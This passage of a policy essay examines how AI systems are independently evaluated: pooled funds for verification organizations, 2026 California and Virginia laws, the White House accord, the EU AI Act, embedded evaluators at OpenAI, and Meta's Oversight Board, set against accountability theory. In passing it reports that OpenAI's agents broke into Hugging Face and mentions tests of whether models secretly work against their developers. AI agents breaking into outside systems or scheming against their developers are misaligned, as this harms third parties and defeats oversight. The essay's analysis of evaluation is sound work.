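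Showing that the excluded experts know more is harder. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) proposes a voting model that would estimate each FDA adviser's skill separately from her bias. The study of bond ratings that became more accurate offers some indirect evidence that these experts know more, since it suggests that close ties to a company can bring information as well as pressure. A panel could get much of that information without letting people with such ties vote. People who had worked for the maker of the grid controller could give evidence and answer questions in public, then leave the room while others wrote the findings.

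### A pooled fund for AI reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues want to stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Their proposal concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems against stated criteria. All four authors work in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from compulsory funding, but the proposal is the most detailed so far and deserves to be judged on its design.

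The law would require companies to pay into a fund for the reviews, with fees based on the size of the company and the complexity of the work. Developers of the most advanced models would pay first, and firms that use those models would be included later. American drug companies have similarly paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. A voluntary fund would be weaker because it would depend on companies choosing to contribute. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

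A fund administrator would assign the reviewers. Qualified IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan, and an independent committee would compare the plans on quality before looking at price. If several bidders were good enough, the committee could rotate the work among them. A company could object that a reviewer had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found.

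The administrator would be part of a larger body that decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, but would have its own governance. Neither companies nor IVOs would help run it. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, much as the US securities regulator does for the board that oversees auditors, and outside accountants would check the fund each year. These rules would protect the fund from industry better than from politicians, who could still replace the people in charge, as American governments have done with their scientific advisers.

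| | Gujarat experiment | Pooled fund for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Pool raised by the researchers | Compulsory company fees |
| Choice of reviewer | Random | Committee compares bids, with possible rotation |
| Payment | Fixed fee, later adjusted for accuracy | Agreed price, paid in stages |
| Checks on the reviewer | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | Oversight body inspects random, high-risk and disputed cases |
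| Reward for good work | Bonus in the second year | Better chance of future assignments |

The fund would follow the main idea of the Gujarat scheme, that a reviewer's income shouldn't depend on pleasing the company. Having a committee choose the reviewer makes sense for AI, because a reviewer who understands power grids may know nothing about medical software. But it brings back some of the discretion that random assignment removed. Bidders will learn what the committee likes. If it prefers tidy, inexpensive plans, it may pass over an IVO that proposes to spend three weeks asking who loses power under each rule and choose one that proposes a standard set of tests. Drawing lots among all qualified bidders would reduce this problem.

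The checks on reviewers are also weaker than Gujarat's, where engineers took the same reading again. Inspecting an IVO's files can show that it followed its plan, but the plan may still have missed something important. Kalkar and colleagues borrow a better idea from forensic laboratories, which is to hide test cases among a reviewer's ordinary work. The fund could send several IVOs a grid specification that deliberately leaves out home ventilators and see which ones notice. This wouldn't show how much to spend on protecting ventilator users, but it would identify reviewers who overlook the choice.

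Even then, a reviewer may have no mandate to discuss the omission. Under the proposal, IVOs check whether a system meets specified requirements, while lawmakers and standards bodies decide which risks matter. That division keeps unelected reviewers from making policy, but it means the fund would mostly pay for conformance checks. Reviewing the specification itself would require a separate mandate and budget line.

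### Who controls access

In Gujarat, an auditor could measure emissions directly by putting an instrument in the chimney. An AI company holds the model, the logs and the records of how it wrote the specification, and paying reviewers from a fund doesn't give them access to any of these. It could even reduce their access. If bond issuers told rating agencies more because they had hired them, an AI company may tell less to a reviewer it didn't choose and can't dismiss.

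Kalkar and colleagues propose that each IVO list the information it needs before testing begins, and that the oversight body judge whether the request is proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Reviewers could work inside secure environments that restrict copying. But Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much protection trade secrets need during an evaluation. An arbitrator would therefore have no agreed standard to apply. Several of the proposed bodies, including the oversight body and the fund administrator, don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

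They would also let an IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Whether this works depends on what happens to the company after such a report. In the Gujarat experiment, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close plants for not filing. Some were exempt or had shut down, but others chose to risk the penalty, and the new rules made no clear difference to how many filed. A company that expects a bad review will prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence" if it carries the same penalty as a bad review, or no penalty at all.

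The grid controller's maker might refuse to share its comparison of how many hours of power the valley would lose under each rule it considered. The reviewer, chosen by lot and paid by the fund, could report only that the evidence was missing. The regulator would then have to keep the controller off the grid until the comparison arrived, even if winter was coming and the reserve plants were already running.

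## Do today's AI evaluators and panels review value choices?

A regulator seeking an outside review of the grid controller in late 2026 could choose from a growing number of AI evaluators, but it would struggle to find one whose job included asking who loses power. Evaluators rarely check proofs, one of the four jobs a review body can do, because the companies that build the most powerful AI models don't offer proofs that those models are safe. Most evaluators do conformance checks. Some test whether a company's own safety tests reveal how its models will behave, which is close to testing a world model. Very few have a mandate to review value choices, and the laws and agreements of 2026 do little to change that.

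AI companies still make such choices, but in prose instead of formulas. A 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators defined a catastrophe, roughly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The companies decide most of the rest, including how dangerous a model may become before they take extra precautions, and which precautions are enough. Those thresholds serve the same purpose as the limit of one in 10,000 in the grid specification.

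### California's verification laws

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers whether they have enough expertise and can stay independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO.

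SB 813 leaves some room for specification review. The agency must consider how well an applicant assesses "the risks posed by an AI system or model", which is broader than checking conformance. An IVO could propose a method that compares how many hours of power each district would lose under several rules, and the agency could designate that IVO. But the maker of the grid controller could hire a different IVO that tests only for software faults.

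The second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry them out. An auditor must tell the company whether it followed its own safety standards and list any serious gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor could therefore record that the controller's maker withheld its comparison of rules for the valley. But the report goes to the maker, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

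Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further. One would have helped certified developers in injury lawsuits by presuming that they had taken reasonable care. Dropping that presumption was probably wise, because it would have given companies a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Another draft, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", which would have required it to decide in public how safe is safe enough. Legislators also changed the definition of a covered audit from a check of whether an AI system met the minimum safety requirements in state law to a review of the company's internal controls.

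LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) shows that Virginia enacted a licensing system for independent verification organizations (IVOs) in April, although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. Virginia's IVOs assess whether AI systems follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. Legislators there therefore chose which harms count, and a ninety-hour power outage would count only if it injured someone or damaged property.

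Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they were to recommend whether the most advanced AI companies should have to host evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A definition could require auditors to list the value choices they find, but the group could answer both questions without considering that.

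### The White House accord and the European rules

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The outsider's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so the outsider checks conformance to the company's own intentions.

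The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't define who may do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's wording confirms the omission. A company could satisfy the accord with a three-day visit from an evaluator chosen for leniency.

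The US government also reviews advanced AI systems, using a voluntary framework under an executive order of 2 June. The public couldn't read its criteria when a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump on 9 September, asking him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has called for a committee vote, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

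The European Union comes closer to having a regulator review value choices. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show they comply. The code lets each company set its own criteria for when such a risk is acceptable, but the company has to justify them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal to score those evaluators on their skills and their independence from the developer. The scores would help the AI Office judge the evaluators, but the office would still have to decide whether the company's criteria for acceptable risk were reasonable.

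| | Who sets the criteria | Is review compulsory? | Who sees the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | IVOs propose methods; a state agency designates IVOs | No | The client; the state gets a yearly report on methods | No penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
| AB 1405 | State law and industry standards | Auditors must register; the law orders no audits | The audited company | Suggested fixes, but no penalty in this law |
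| White House accord | The companies | No | A committee of the company's board | The committee should make sure the company fixes it |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, which must justify its criteria | Assessment is; signing the code isn't | The AI Office | The Commission can demand changes, impose fines or restrict the model |

### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing access inside an AI company. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow its rival Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research,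 investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Anthropic later agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It said its employees should share information with METR staff, with exceptions such as the design of its models. The Wall Street Journal reported these terms in a story that Hindustan Times carried under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

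OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work secretly against their developers. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

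All four will examine OpenAI's models or its evidence about them, but none is tasked with asking whether OpenAI accepts too much risk. Transluce may come closest to doing so. It and OpenAI hope to run a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. Someone who saw those decisions could report which risks OpenAI had knowingly accepted, even without judging whether it should have.

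Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. That is much more than most outsiders get, but still only part of what OpenAI's researchers can use.

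Apollo's terms for publishing are better than those England's exam regulator offered the Royal Statistical Society, which refused them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI won't, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

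### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators often learn which documents to ask for by talking with employees. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about such conversations. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and denies that the decision to fire them had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to the Hindustan Times story, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety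 researcher, and security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with that person.

The researchers reject this. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni denied sharing any intellectual property. In their letter, they said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely about safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

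Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI hasn't publicly specified what the three disclosed. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and disappearing messages would worry most security teams. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who meets Apollo's team next month may not know what they're allowed to say and may decide to say less. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides. An engineer at the grid company could then mention the valley without wondering whether she could lose her job.

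### The evaluators' own standards and their critic

Evaluators have tried to define acceptable terms for being embedded in companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write. Companies should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and views. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings after a short, limited redaction process. They should be protected from retaliation, including by having funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They should also have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees.

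OpenAI's November agreements don't meet the last condition. The second condition, on differing views, comes closest to covering value choices, but the letter calls for each organisation to have "deep relevant technical expertise". An association of home ventilator users probably wouldn't qualify, even though it could explain better than most engineers why a 50-minute blackout matters.

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's longer standard for independent evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about science and technology, thinks the forum's members aren't independent enough to write such standards. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities that fund many of the evaluators. Many of these charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do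 the most good with its donations. He also says that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators, and asks whether anyone would trust an oil-safety organisation with the same ties to BP and Shell.

People involved in the forum replied by directing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. After reading it, he argued in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), that the standard's checklist has a question about whether staff work for the company now, but none about whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the answer to the employment question was "No" while one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks. California's AB 1405 would go further for the audits it covers by forbidding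 anyone working on an audit to negotiate a job with the company. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards.

Another gap is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although it bars the company under review from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

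He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access as leverage over evaluators. Evaluators seem to worry about this too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly who worked on both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears them say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

Bak-Coleman has documented ties but has not shown that anyone softened a report, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to OpenAI. The funding may have more effect on which dangers evaluators study than on what they report. Many of the donors he describes care most about AI causing human extinction, so the organisations they support may become very good at detecting rogue agents but have no one who studies how an automated system shares out blackouts. If so, donors would be helping to decide which harms count, and a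 conflict-of-interest form wouldn't show it.

### Three scientific panels

Governments have also set up panels to assess AI in general. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommended them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must write a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase close to the motto of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Before any scientist joined, governments had limited the panel's mandate to non-military uses of AI and so excluded harms from autonomous weapons.

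The *International AI Safety Report* came out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and about 100 experts write it. Around 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text, unlike the scientists who draft the IPCC's summaries. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Rudner's argument concerns the same question of how much evidence is enough, which the report leaves governments to answer.

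The EU's scientific panel has more influence over individual models. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests. They advise the AI Office and help it develop ways of testing models. They can also issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk. The Commission then decides what to do. Unlike the other two panels, this one can seek documents from a developer by asking the Commission to demand information.

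An alert involves a value choice, because the experts must decide how strong a suspicion has to be before they issue one, and the law doesn't specify a probability. They could publish the threshold they applied, as a reviewer of the grid's world model could publish the factor of nine. Even so, the alert would concern one model's dangers. None of the three panels has the task of examining a company's specification and asking whether someone else should have written it differently.

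### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a better precedent for that task. The board, which began hearing cases in 2020, decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It also judges Meta's rules against international human rights standards. Its work includes specification review because it can find that Meta followed a rule correctly and that the rule itself was wrong.

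Meta's rule on the word "shaheed" is a good example of a value choice that the Oversight Board reviewed. Speakers of Arabic and several other languages often translate the word as "martyr", but it has other meanings. Meta treated it as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. By Meta's account, the rule led to more removals than any other word or phrase. A conformance check would have tested whether moderators removed the posts that the rule covered. In March 2024 the board instead found that the rule suppressed news reporting and ordinary discussion, and recommended removing such posts only if they contained other signs of violence or broke another rule. Meta had asked for the board's opinion, and agreed that summer to change its approach.

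Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's recommendations about rules, but it must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. In 2023, for example, the board considered a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence. Meta removed the video as ordered but rejected a recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

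In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had acted on about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is an impressive share for advice that Meta can ignore, but the figure counts every recommendation equally, and translating a rule into another language is much easier for Meta than suspending a head of government. The board may also propose what it thinks Meta will accept, which would raise the percentage.

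Meta funds the Oversight Board. In 2022 it added $150 million to the board's trust, and the board has no other large source of income. Meta also controls much of the information the board receives. In 2021 the board said that the company, then called Facebook, had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The board learned how extensive the system was largely from press reports based on a former employee's documents.

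Meta can also change its rules without consulting the board. In January 2025 it made its largest change in years this way, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and called on it to assess their effect on human rights. The board remains active, and in January 2026 it took its first case about Meta's power to permanently disable an account. A grid company that set up a similar board could let it rule on one household's complaint about a blackout, then change the formula for sharing out power cuts the following week without consulting it.

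### Who would decide which risks matter?

Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators and standards bodies, rather than independent verification organizations (IVOs), decide which risks warrant intervention. Voters can't remove an IVO, and skill in testing software gives its staff no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. An IVO might also have a financial interest in listing more risks, because each one would bring in more work.

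The argument is good if legislators or standards bodies actually make those decisions. Legislatures have started to. California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is a value choice that anyone can read and any legislator can try to amend. But a legislature can't set a threshold for every AI system, and most have set very few. The EU's AI Office could do more, since companies have to justify their risk criteria to it, but its staff would have to question those criteria instead of just confirming that they exist. Courts can intervene after something goes wrong, so a lawsuit over the valley would come after the 90 hours without power. ITPro reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

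Where none of these has acted, the companies make the choice. The White House accord leaves the standards to its signatories, and under SB 813 the maker of the controller can pick an IVO whose methods suit it. The IVOs can't entirely avoid the choice either, because the metrics they use in a test determine which harms it can detect. For example, an IVO that measures total household-hours takes a position on the valley, even if unintentionally.

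Verifiers could respect the division of labour and still be useful if they had to report the value choices they find without ruling on them. An IVO could write that the specification counts every lost hour equally, that this allows one district to lose 90 hours, and that it found no public decision to permit this. The energy regulator or the legislature would then have to decide whether to permit it, or the public would see that they hadn't. SB 813 doesn't require such a statement, but the state agency could ask for one in its criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must first convene working groups on standards and criteria. The law guarantees places to engineers from competing AI companies and to experts on AI safety, but lets the agency decide whether to invite anyone from the valley.

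## Does scrutiny by unelected experts count as democratic accountability?

Suppose a review body told the energy regulator that no public decision allows the grid controller to leave the valley without power for 90 hours. The review body would have scrutinized the company that wrote the specification. Whether anyone had held the company to account would depend on what it then had to do, and on whether the people who could compel it were acting for the public.

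### Bovens's conditions, applied to the grid

Accountability, as Bovens defines it, includes an obligation to explain, and a company that volunteers its reasons is under no such obligation. It could publicly justify the limit of one in 10,000 while this brought good publicity, then stop when the questions became awkward. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to justify their risk criteria to the AI Office.

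The forum must also be able to ask questions. A reviewer who hasn't seen the company's comparison of rules can ask about the valley but can't tell whether the answer leaves something out.

A conformance check uses the specification as its standard, but a body that reviews the specification itself needs a different one. Meta's Oversight Board uses international human rights standards, but these don't set how many hours of power a district may lose. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) include a requirement that Bovens's definition lacks: people must generally recognise both the standard and the forum's authority as legitimate. If a few engineers announced that no district should lose more than ten hours, the company could fairly ask who had authorised that limit.

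Most review bodies can't impose consequences, but they may not have to. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a chain in which an auditor has the right to truthful answers and someone else has the right to impose sanctions. The public then holds the author to account indirectly. This works only if whoever can impose sanctions is willing to do so. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), for example, reported its estimate for the 2025 tax law to the same Congress that was passing the law, so only voters could impose a consequence.

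Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which comes after a decision, from checks and balances, which can prevent one. In the US Constitution, a presidential veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. By their definition, a regulator that refuses to license the controller is using a check, while one that fines the company after a blackout in the valley is holding it to account. The check is more useful to the people in the valley because it can prevent the blackout. But the two can overlap, because the specification's author has already made the value choices by the time a review begins and can be made to defend them before the controller runs.

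### Those who grant power and those who live with it

A manufacturer's shareholders can question its managers, judge them and dismiss them. That meets Bovens's definition of accountability even if the shareholders know nothing about the people the company affects, so meeting the definition doesn't show that the body holding someone to account acts for the public.

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, it is the people who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, it is the people affected by their decisions. These models can conflict, as they do at the World Bank. Governments created the bank and fund it, and its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign after he severely antagonised the US government. This is how the delegation model should work, but it doesn't make the bank accountable to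 the poor people who live with its projects. In elections, the two groups are usually the same, because voters both choose a government and live under its laws.

If the energy regulator had commissioned the grid specification, the company would answer to the regulator under the delegation model and to the households under the participation model. But a company that writes its own specification and sells the controller may never have received power from anyone. Grant and Keohane warn that, for this reason, people who think only about delegation can overlook firms.

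The participation model has its own difficulty, which is deciding who counts as affected. If being affected were enough, they point out, everyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The grid at least serves a known set of 100,000 households, but there is no such boundary around the people a general-purpose AI model affects.

A review body doesn't fit either model well. It hasn't given the company any power, and its members may live nowhere near the valley. *Accountability in transnational relations* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2010) raises a similar problem about legal accountability, which doesn't usually rest on delegation. A judge can hold a company liable without having given it any power.

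### A surrogate for the valley

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein's concept of surrogate accountability better describes what the review body would be doing. *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007) starts from a standard model in which people hold someone to account by imposing sanctions when that person fails in an obligation without a good excuse. Weak people can't do this to powerful ones, so Rubenstein proposes that a third party act on behalf of the weak.

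Dania (2021), in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space*, explains that a surrogate can step in at the stage of setting standards, gathering information, or imposing sanctions. In one of Rubenstein's examples, campaign groups sanction the World Bank for failing to protect or compensate Chinese peasants affected by its projects. On the grid, the review body could gather the information and the regulator could impose the sanction. The valley's residents need this help even though they live in a democracy, because their 2,000 households are only 2% of the region, they can't read the specification, and they can't connect their homes to another grid.

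Rubenstein calls surrogate accountability second best. She defends it because inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, and people need whatever benefits of accountability they can get in the meantime. But the peasants can't sanction campaign groups that serve them badly. A surrogate also changes whom the powerful try to persuade. Rubenstein observes that the powerful have more reason to convince people of their good conduct when those people help decide the sanctions. If the people in the valley could punish the company, it would have a reason to explain itself to them, but with a surrogate in place, it will send its engineers to the reviewers instead.

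She would judge surrogates by how closely their actions match what the people themselves would have done. Residents with the money and training to investigate would probably have asked about home ventilators early on. Reviewers who spent a year checking the arithmetic and never asked about ventilators would have been poor surrogates, even if their report was accurate.

Koenig-Archibugi doubts that outsiders can usually tell who is acting for others and who is promoting their own interests or values. The objection is fair, because nearly every lobby group claims to speak for someone. Reviewers of the grid could make their claim to act for residents easier to test by publishing what residents asked them to investigate alongside what they investigated.

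### Bodies kept at a distance from elections

Rubenstein treats the missing sanction as a defect, but the political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought distance from voters could be an advantage. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he distinguished an agent, who carries out instructions, from a trustee, who receives independent powers to protect a long-term commitment. A minister may sincerely promise a strict blackout limit, then loosen it before an election to reduce bills. A body whose members serve fixed terms under a clear legal duty has less reason to do this. Majone would control such a body through precise legal objectives, published reasons, review by courts and criticism from other experts.

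But Majone confined the argument to decisions that can make people better off overall. He thought elected politicians should make the choices that mainly take from some people to give to others. His case would support a body that guards an overall blackout limit, but not one that decides how to share power cuts between the valley and the city. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix objected in 2006 that many of the regulations Majone had in mind also create winners and losers. The overall limit does too, because a stricter one costs poor households a larger share of their income.

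American law has moved away from Majone's position. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees the ruling as part of an attempt to make government easier to understand. If the president can dismiss an agency's head, the public knows whom to blame for the agency's decisions. Caputo accepts that accountability has eroded but thinks the court's remedy will weaken the expertise that government needs. In the valley's case, being able to blame the president is of limited use if he can also replace the official who would have reported the 90 hours.

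The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives another reason for keeping some public decisions at a distance from elections. He thinks people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person leaves them alone. An electoral majority can have this kind of power over a minority. Pettit therefore wants citizens to be both authors of public decisions, who vote, and editors, who can contest decisions that ignore their interests. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) argues that parliaments should keep some decisions, such as criminal sentencing policy, at arm's length, because public anger can push politicians towards choices that few people would defend on reflection.

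This view fits the valley's case better than Majone's argument. If the other 98% preferred not to rotate the power cuts, the valley's residents would lose any vote on it, but they might still win an argument for rotation. To contest the rule, they would need to know the reasons for it, have a way to object, and get a hearing from someone willing to change it. A review body could supply the reasons by reporting how much each district would lose under each rule.

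Contesting a decision takes effort, however, and the company can do it too. Caputo describes the recent revision of the American limit on fine particles, where changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation. A family's letter could easily be overlooked among so many comments, while a manufacturer can pay lawyers to make sure its comments are read. Courts may also be a weak last resort when the subject is technical. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

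### What legislators would have to decide

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should insulate a body such as a central bank from politics only under strict conditions. They must be able to state its goal clearly, society's preferences about that goal must be fairly stable, and there should be reason to think that politicians couldn't keep to the goal themselves. The body's tools should be likely to work, and there should be outside experts who can criticise its decisions. Above all, the body must not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Elected legislators must make those choices and be able to oversee the body afterwards.

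His model is the Bank of England's control of interest rates. The government sets an inflation target, and the bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. A parliament could similarly set a blackout limit of one in 10,000 and a cap of ten lost hours per household. The review body would then judge whether the evidence showed that a controller met both.

AI specifications would currently fail several of Tucker's tests. Few societies have settled preferences about the risks of AI, and many of the outside experts have ties to the companies or to the same funders. His conditions also depend on what counts as a "big" choice. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, and Tucker can treat this as a side effect of controlling inflation. A reviewer who considered only the region's total could see the 90 hours as a side effect too, even though they would be the most important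 thing about the specification in the valley.

Legislators could reduce this ambiguity by requiring reviewers to refer some choices back to the legislature. For example, a law might require referral of any rule that allows one group to lose more than ten times the average. The controller that cuts off the valley would then need a legislative vote, because the valley loses 50 times the regional average of 1.8 hours per household. The threshold of ten is also a value choice, but legislators can debate it without training in formal methods.

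Tucker wrote his conditions for bodies that exercise power. A body that only reports what a specification contains takes much less power away from legislators, so it needs to meet fewer of those conditions. It can still influence the outcome by leaving things out of its reports.

### When one number is both aim and means

Tucker's division resembles one that the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose their society's aims, and experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Everyone has an equal claim to a say about the aims, even though some people know far more than others about the means. Ordinary people can therefore help to govern without technical training.

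A blackout limit is hard to place in this division between aims and means. An engineer may regard a limit of one in 10,000 as a means of providing reliable and affordable electricity, but it also settles how much of one aim people should give up for the other. Citizens who choose the limit are also choosing reserve plants they know little about, while engineers who choose it are choosing an aim for everyone else.

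Sometimes a calculation can separate the two parts. Suppose that tightening the limit from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would cost each of the 100,000 households £2 a year, or £200,000 in total. The change reduces the yearly probability of a blackout by 0.0009, so it is worth the money only if avoiding a blackout is worth at least

£200,000 / 0.0009 ≈ £222 million

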